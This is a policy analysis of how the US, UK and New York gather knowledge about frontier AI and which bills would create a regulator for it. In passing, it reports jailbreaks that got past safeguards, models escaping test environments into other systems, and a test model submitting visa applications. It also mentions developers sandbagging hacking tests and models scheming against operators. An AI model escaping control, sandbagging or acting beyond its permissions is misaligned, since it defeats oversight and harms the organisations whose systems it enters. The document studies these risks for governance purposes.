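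Spaceflight can't produce enough evidence of this kind within any reasonable period. A hundred flights without a death would only rule out, at the same level of confidence, a rate worse than about three fatal flights in a hundred. The Space Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, so a private vehicle could pass that test and still be more dangerous than the Shuttle. More time doesn't necessarily bring more flights, either. Virgin Galactic retired its working spaceplane in June 2024 to build a new model, and Blue Origin announced in January 2026 that it would stop flying New Shepard for at least two years. The learning period has continued while two of the three main companies have not been flying passengers.

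In 2015, Congress required the Transportation Department to identify signs that the industry was ready for a safety framework, which might include rules. In its 2017 response, the department considered why people were flying, how large and complex the industry had become, and how safe it was, but set no threshold for introducing rules. Congress then extended the ban again, to another set date.

The exception for deaths and close calls is the closest thing to a trigger in either case, but it only permits the FAA to act. Congress could have imposed a duty to respond, like the one that applies to NTSB recommendations, without forcing the agency to write a bad rule. After the 2014 crash, the FAA would then have had to either propose a safeguard or say publicly why none was needed.

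## Government AI testing bodies without rulemaking power

The bodies that study advanced AI for the British and American governments have almost no legal power over companies, whereas NHTSA and the FAA had some while they studied self-driving cars and spacecraft. Both governments founded their AI bodies in November 2023, before either had written rules for frontier models, so these bodies are the closest real examples of the insight stage. They have learned a good deal, but companies decide how much the bodies see.

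### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where Musk called for a referee. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up that spring with £100 million. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. It is part of the science and technology department, and by 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of them hired from leading AI companies. Sunak had asked Musk whether governments could build expertise fast enough, and the institute's staffing suggests that they can with enough funding.

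The institute's researchers measure what models can do in areas such as hacking and biology, and try to defeat the safeguards that companies put on them. In April 2026 they published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. They had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. They estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

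A regulator could use a result like that, but the institute is not one and cannot order a company to do anything. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties, and planned to consult on it first. Ministers kept postponing the consultation, partly to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration. By the end of 2025 they had published neither the consultation nor the bill.

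The institute soon needed the legal right of access that the bill might have given it. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models, which the institute would normally have tested before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

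A British law might not have solved this problem, because the companies would have faced contradictory demands from two governments, and the American government can do them far more damage. But because the arrangement was voluntary, the institute had no obligation to point to when a third party asked the companies to stop.

### CAISI and its agreements

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic giving it access to major new models before and after release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Lutnick complained that people had used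 national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The testing continued, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). That autumn it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government and its agreements as voluntary. A company may therefore decline to sign one or hold back a particular model. Bills in Congress would establish CAISI by statute.

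CAISI does not need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had made no promises to the government but had released its models for download. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

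The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes CAISI's evaluations as rigorous and says they have earned it credibility with industry and government. CAISI's operating budget is only $15 million, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan. Britain spends roughly five or six times CAISI's budget on its own institute, although the leading AI companies are mostly American.

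CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration dropped a plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher as director, and The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports a later resignation. By November CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

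### The reporting rule that never took effect

The United States briefly required AI developers to report to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft of the model, and its safety test results. Those results included whether testers could jailbreak the model, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

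In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to declare any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The public had until October 11 to comment.

The proposal set no safety standard, so a company could have reported alarming test results and still released the model. Much like NHTSA's order on crash reports, it was a binding rule meant to give the government insight. Musk had left open whether companies could refuse to tell a regulator what they were doing, and the proposal would have required them to disclose it.

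Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. Republicans and companies had objected that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose, and they had a point, since Congress had not written it with AI safety in mind. NHTSA's crash-reporting order survived the change of president in a milder form. It rested on a vehicle safety law that gives the agency ongoing duties, whereas the Defense Production Act does not require a president to ask AI companies for anything.

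The loss mattered about 17 months later, when officials and Anthropic disagreed over how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should worry. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared severity scale might have prevented it. A year and a half of compulsory test reports would have been a good basis for one.

### A cancelled signing, then a voluntary system

Mythos changed the administration's attitude to testing. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order that would let developers submit their most capable models for government review at least 90 days before release. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on May 21 but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying in. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president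 that morning and passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up.

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed the draft and that OpenAI supported it. If that is right, Musk opposed a mild version of the insight stage he had called for three years earlier. He may have objected only to the 90 days, which is a long time in this industry.

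Trump signed a shorter version on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several departments to design a classified test and a voluntary access framework within 60 days. The test would measure models' hacking ability, and models above a set threshold would count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together. The order says this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

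The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Under the order, the director is to consult cybersecurity and defence officials and the president's science adviser, but CAISI has no say in the decision, even though it had been testing models for two years. This arrangement makes some sense for hacking, where the NSA has unmatched expertise, but less for biological weapons or loss of control, which the test does not cover.

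### The export ban and the staggered release

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on June 9. Officials had asked the company to pause the release but failed to persuade it, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, saying it had to do so to comply.

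Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In a memo to employees quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model". CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead, and the company released the model to the public two days later.

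The White House denied having approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted", an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

Officials then finished the framework the June order had called for. On August 4 they showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish it, and it was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By one account, it covers only models that match the best available, pose a national security risk and are closed, meaning their developers do not let others download them.

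This consultation was much narrower than notice and comment. Smaller developers, and those that publish their models, had no chance to object to a text that could shape their market. Fortune reports that they fear customers will come to prefer models the government has reviewed. A developer could train a model to do badly on a hacking test, which is a good reason to keep the test secret. That reason does not apply to the framework's procedures, such as how long a review may last or how a company can dispute the result.

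### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On September 29, Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Musk signing for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

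These arrangements are sensible and similar to those at large banks, but banks also have a government supervisor who can punish them when the arrangements fail. The AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Boeing likewise paid the employees who approved its designs for the FAA, but the FAA could at least refuse a certificate. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord's text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it specifies no date or event that would trigger this.

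On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models. Trump had appointed Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, to that council in March, so the heads of two companies that signed the accord may help write the government's risk assessment.

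A deadline for the learning stage improves on Musk's proposal and the Senate's 2023 forums. However, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It plans a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents early. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they named no penalty. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

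The task force met the six companies again in early December and agreed on dates. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the auditor requirement in December by signing a contract, before any auditing is done.

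In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. This may improve coordination, which had been poor. It also puts the people who measure a model's dangers under the people who negotiate its release. Congress took crash investigation away from the Commerce Department in 1938 because of a similar conflict.

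### Whether companies now need federal approval

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review system is voluntary in name only. It says the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. In its view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

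| What officials want | Where it comes from | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | CAISI's agreements and the June order | Yes |
| A slower or narrower release | Private requests | Yes, but Anthropic did and then faced an export ban |
| Outside auditors and internal controls | The September accord and the December dates | Yes |
| Reports of incidents | The task force's planned system | No federal law requires them |
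| An end to foreign access | The Commerce Department's export order | No |

The argument is right about the largest American developers. An export order is legally binding and can take effect at once, and one such order closed a product to Americans as well as foreigners. No company with a new model worth billions of dollars will want to test whether the government would issue another. But the system still differs from prior approval. Anthropic released Fable 5 without consent, and the government had to act afterwards. Developers of downloadable models reportedly fall outside the framework. A company contesting a decision has no published standard to cite, whereas a reactor developer can argue from the NRC's rules and take a refusal to court.

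The largest developers face much of the delay that a licensing system would cause, but the public gets few of its safeguards. Officials do not have to explain why they held up one model and not another. As an example of how a president could abuse this, the Center for American Progress says officials might secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

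### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of the voluntary approach first argue that it is fast. The American institute had agreements with two leading companies about nine months after it was founded, far less time than the FAA has spent on its drone rule. Both sides can also change a testing agreement as soon as they see that it needs changing. Altman called the GPT-5.6 talks "a very productive process" and said both sides would do better next time.

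Companies may also be more candid with a body that cannot punish them. Aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs, depends on the same idea. A developer that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model gives them commercial secrets and possibly evidence for a lawsuit. If a law compelled access, the developer could hand over the minimum and route everything through lawyers. The administration also prefers cooperation. In September the vice president publicly defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

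Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that voluntary review has drawbacks. Labs that take part release models later than labs that don't, and CAISI might lack the staff to keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting. Their reason, published 17 days before the export order, is that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, and probably overreach.

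The export order also weakened the argument that developers will be more candid with a body that doesn't regulate them. NASA can promise pilots confidentiality because it does not regulate them. A developer that reports a serious jailbreak to CAISI is now reporting it to part of the department that pulled Fable 5 from the market. Officials can't easily rely on companies' trust while threatening an export ban to make them cooperate.

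### Where the knowledge went

The testing bodies have shown that outsiders can measure dangerous abilities before a model is generally available, and that safeguards differ greatly between developers. Their work has also affected individual releases, most clearly GPT-5.6, but it has not produced a federal rule that binds AI developers. The closest thing to one in 2026 was the export order. According to Axios, the warning behind it came from Amazon, which had told officials about the kind of jailbreak that led to the order.

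Part of the reason is that the agencies are short of experts. Frazier told Axios that fewer than 1 per cent of people with doctorates in AI go into government. But Britain hired experts and still has not used their findings to write the rules its ministers promised, so the obstacle there was political.

US agencies must disclose the data behind a proposed rule. That will make a later AI rule harder to write, because much of what the government now knows comes from a classified test, an unpublished framework and a centre that no longer publishes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify.

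## Bills and laws that would create an AI regulator

By early December 2026 Congress had not created an AI regulator, but its members had introduced or drafted several bills that would. New York had passed a law giving a state office power to make rules about frontier models. The federal bills differ on what should come first. One would set aside about a year for testing models before anyone decided how to regulate them. Others would put duties on companies at once or within about 18 months, on the expectation that the regulator would learn from the reports and tests that followed.

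### A year of compulsory testing, then a plan

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to the three-stage model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have supercomputers and long experience of classified weapons work. Any developer whose system crossed a set threshold of computing power would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme's stated purpose is to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight" (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

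MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that the department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days. Under the bill before the U.S. Senate, this plan must analyse the test results, including any signs that models can copy themselves or scheme against their operators, and recommend standards, certification and licensing that fit those results. The department could also propose a new agency.

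Congress would therefore legislate twice, the second time with evidence, so it would not have to foresee every power a regulator might need before anyone has studied the subject. But the 360-day deadline applies to the Energy Department, not Congress, which could receive the plan and do nothing, much as it did after the Senate's 2023 forums.

In the meantime, the bill would protect the public by forbidding developers to release a covered system without complying with the programme. ObjectSecurity, a security company, puts the penalty at at least $1 million a day. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a stricter ban that would require a system to meet safety criteria before release. The milder reading seems more likely, because the programme exists to collect evidence and the bill leaves standards to the later plan.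 On that reading, a company that submitted to every test could still release a model that did badly.

Companies would have no formal stage for giving their opinion. They would receive feedback on their own models and could lobby Congress about the plan like anyone else.

The bill has not become law. Two narrower bills from 2026 would also fund learning without setting any rules. In June, the House science committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the act responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow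 the automation of AI research.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and deadlines

The FRONTIER Act would give its regulator much less time to study. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They had published an earlier version in June as part of a draft called the Great American AI Act, then revised it over seven weeks of comments from outsiders, according to Capitol Releases. The sponsors therefore did a good deal of consulting before the agency existed.

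As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's reporting order. Operations used in any later retraining count towards the total.

Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. When the developer releases the model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It must report a serious incident to the government within 72 hours, or to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The June draft had allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

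A developer moves up to the "large" tier if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must then register with the government, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with that framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' safety measures.

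Each higher tier sets a minimum for both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. This is a gap, because a powerful model can cause harm while its developer is still using it privately, which is why the bill covers internal use.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official would have to finish three rules through notice and comment within 180 days of the law's passage. The rules would set the minimum content of a safety framework, govern how verification organisations are licensed, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require a new disclosure. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another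 law to cover those models.

The 180-day limit is very tight. The White House may normally take up to 90 days to review proposed rules and another 90 to review final ones. If it did, and the public had 60 days to comment, those steps alone would take 240 days, and the Under Secretary would first have to hire staff to draft the proposals. When Congress gave the FAA four months just to propose its drone rule, the agency took almost fifteen, even though it had experienced staff and a committee's draft to work from.

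The bill limits the damage from late rules. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after the law passed, even if the Under Secretary had not finished the rule, and the bill itself lists nine subjects that a framework must cover.

The duty to hire a verification organisation begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organisation able to take on the work, so it has no fixed date. If the licensing rule came out on time and the first licence followed the same day, the largest developers would have about 18 months after the law passed to hire one. Each month of delay in licensing would give them another month. Old medical devices stayed on the market for decades under a similar arrangement.

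### What a verification organisation would check

A verification organisation would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how large and how likely each is. Suppose a model were expected to bring $100 billion in benefits, with a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $1 trillion. On the simplest reading, the expected loss is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefits, so the model would pass. The FAA would not accept a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident for an airliner. The test also takes no account of who gains and who loses, although the company would receive much of the benefit while other people suffered most of the harm.

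The procedure is stronger than the standard. The developer must give the organisation unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. At least every six months, the organisation writes a report and sends it to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it before the Under Secretary sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the organisation then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident.

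However, the bill sets no fine for ignoring the organisation's advice, and a developer may lawfully decline to make recommended repairs. It can owe up to $1 million a day for refusing access, skipping a report or misrepresenting what it has done. The Under Secretary's rules might require some repairs, since they must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

The developer also chooses which licensed organisation to hire. The bill tries to stop organisations from competing to be lenient by requiring applicants for a licence to show that they are independent of the industry. The Under Secretary must also revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored it. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the organisations were still independent.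 But the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of the usual reasons for an inspector to be careful.

### Emergency orders

From the day the law passed, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, without waiting for the Under Secretary's rules. This power would cover models still in training and models used only inside the company. It would be the bill's main protection during the first 18 months.

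An order would require a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve one of the listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the government could therefore learn about many events but act only on large ones. For example, a company would have to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) even if nobody had yet misused them, but the theft alone would not justify an order.

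According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

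This would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. If the law had been in force in June 2026, Anthropic would have had a strong argument that the Commerce Department could not use an export order for that purpose, although the government might have replied that it was acting for other reasons.

A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, but the Secretary would not have to act. The FAA was similarly free to let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. Congress could require the Secretary to reply by a deadline, as it does for the NTSB's recommendations.

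Another bill, from California Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### State laws and the revised FRONTIER Act

The July bill would have prevented states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office named laws in California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets.

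This was the most controversial part of the sponsors' work. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued that the June draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but that its broad override of state laws made it worse than nothing overall. After the sponsors narrowed the override, he told them that the July version was "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was less enthusiastic, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) suggests.

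The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued that the timing of an override matters as much as its breadth. It was commenting on a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI had published. Congress can cancel state laws in a sentence, but the test methods and qualified assessors meant to replace them will take years to develop, and in the meantime the public could have neither. The July bill risked such a gap because its override would take effect immediately, while its verification duty would start at least a year and a half later.

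*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since published a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in force. The revised version keeps a regulator in the Commerce Department, the verification organisations and the power to block dangerous models, and it still contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July bill with her, has not signed on, though Trahan says they are still talking.

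### Approval, embedded evaluators and limits on growth

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on verification organisations rather than government testing. Hashim and colleagues describe it as putting the Trump administration's current approach into law. That could also help companies, because a statute would be public, while officials have kept the framework secret since August.

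A regulator that must approve each release needs to know more at the start than one under any of the other designs. Its officials have to reach a decision even about a model they don't understand, while officials who can only issue emergency orders may take no action. Schiff's regulator would need a standard for approving releases almost as soon as it opened.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a full discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would have the government learn about AI models directly, by placing evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended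 actions their models took against other people.

The draft goes further than the other bills in regulating the speed of development. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into developing frontier models. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No regulator of aircraft, reactors or medical devices has a power quite like this. The NRC, for example, can refuse to license a reactor but can't limit how quickly reactors improve.

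In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders, and had shared the outline to invite criticism. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

The Secretary's power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Some delay is hard to avoid because CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director, and it would have to recruit enough evaluators to work inside every leading company. But companies could start reporting incidents and giving evaluators access long before CAISI had finished writing standards.

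### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. Politico published it on October 16, 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the leading developers. The developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The government could block a model that posed a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

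These numbers match the FRONTIER Act's, but that July bill lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court before it could block anything. Requiring court approval first would protect a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order, which Anthropic has recent reason to fear. It would also leave a model running while the court decided whether the danger was imminent.

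Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that passing a weak law might prevent a stronger one later. Anthropic said the draft set out policies it had openly advocated since June. The draft would also override some state laws, though the company has said it will rewrite that part. No member of Congress had introduced the bill by early December.

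### New York's office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above the same 10^26 threshold. They must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

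The law creates an office to oversee them in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can make binding rules to carry out the Act. Under New York's ordinary procedure, it would publish a proposal and take comments for at least 60 days. It is one of the few AI oversight bodies that can both collect information and make rules based on it, though it has no deadline for making them.

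The office can make rules about what companies disclose and how they report, but it can't stop a release. The version of the bill the legislature first passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with Hochul removed that ban. If Congress doesn't preempt state laws, the office may give the federal government some early evidence of how useful incident reports are to a regulator.

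| | Who gathers knowledge | What they can compel | Required consultation | When rules are due | Protection before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Testing of models above a computing threshold | Congress receives a plan and decides | Plan within 360 days; no date for rules | No release unless the developer takes part |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Under Secretary and verification organisations | Incident reports from all; full access to the largest developers | Public, through notice and comment | Three rules within 180 days | Emergency orders; reports on new models |
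| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests before release or internal use | Public, through notice and comment | Most measures start after 18 months | Emergency orders |
| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the state's financial regulator | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Public, through the state's notice and comment | No deadline | Duties in the Act itself |

### A regulator the president can dismiss

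The federal regulators in these bills would all be part of the Energy or Commerce Department, whose heads the president can dismiss for any reason. Until recently, Congress could instead create a commission whose members the president could remove only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the commission, without alleging neglect or misconduct. The Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

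A 2020 ruling on the consumer finance regulator had already left Congress little power to stop a president from firing the single head of an agency. After *Slaughter*, Congress can't expect to protect an AI regulator by having five members lead it. A commission might still be worth having, since several members with different backgrounds may make fewer mistakes than one, but it would no longer be much harder for a president to control than an agency with one head.

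The decision therefore changes the FRONTIER Act less than it might seem to, because the Commerce Secretary already answered to the president. The bill relies on procedure rather than independence from the president. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company for political reasons would have to put findings in writing, send the order to Congress and defend it before a judge. Those safeguards work well against improper orders, but they do almost nothing if the Secretary fails to issue a necessary one, perhaps because the president is friendly with the company or doesn't want to upset the stock market. The Under Secretary could object, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and does not need that official's agreement.

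State attorneys general, who don't answer to the president, could partly make up for this. Under the July bill, they could choose to receive developers' incident and assessment reports, and could sue for penalties themselves when a company broke the reporting or verification rules. New York's office doesn't answer to the president either, which is another reason it matters that the later bills leave state laws in place.

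### Whether the FRONTIER Act could work as written

The July version of the bill depends heavily on one official but does little to set up the office. It creates the Under Secretary in a line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint this official, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill authorises no budget and no special pay for technical experts, whom AI companies can pay far more than the government does. Its fees would cover only the cost of the company register. The June draft gave the Under Secretary's duties to CAISI, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

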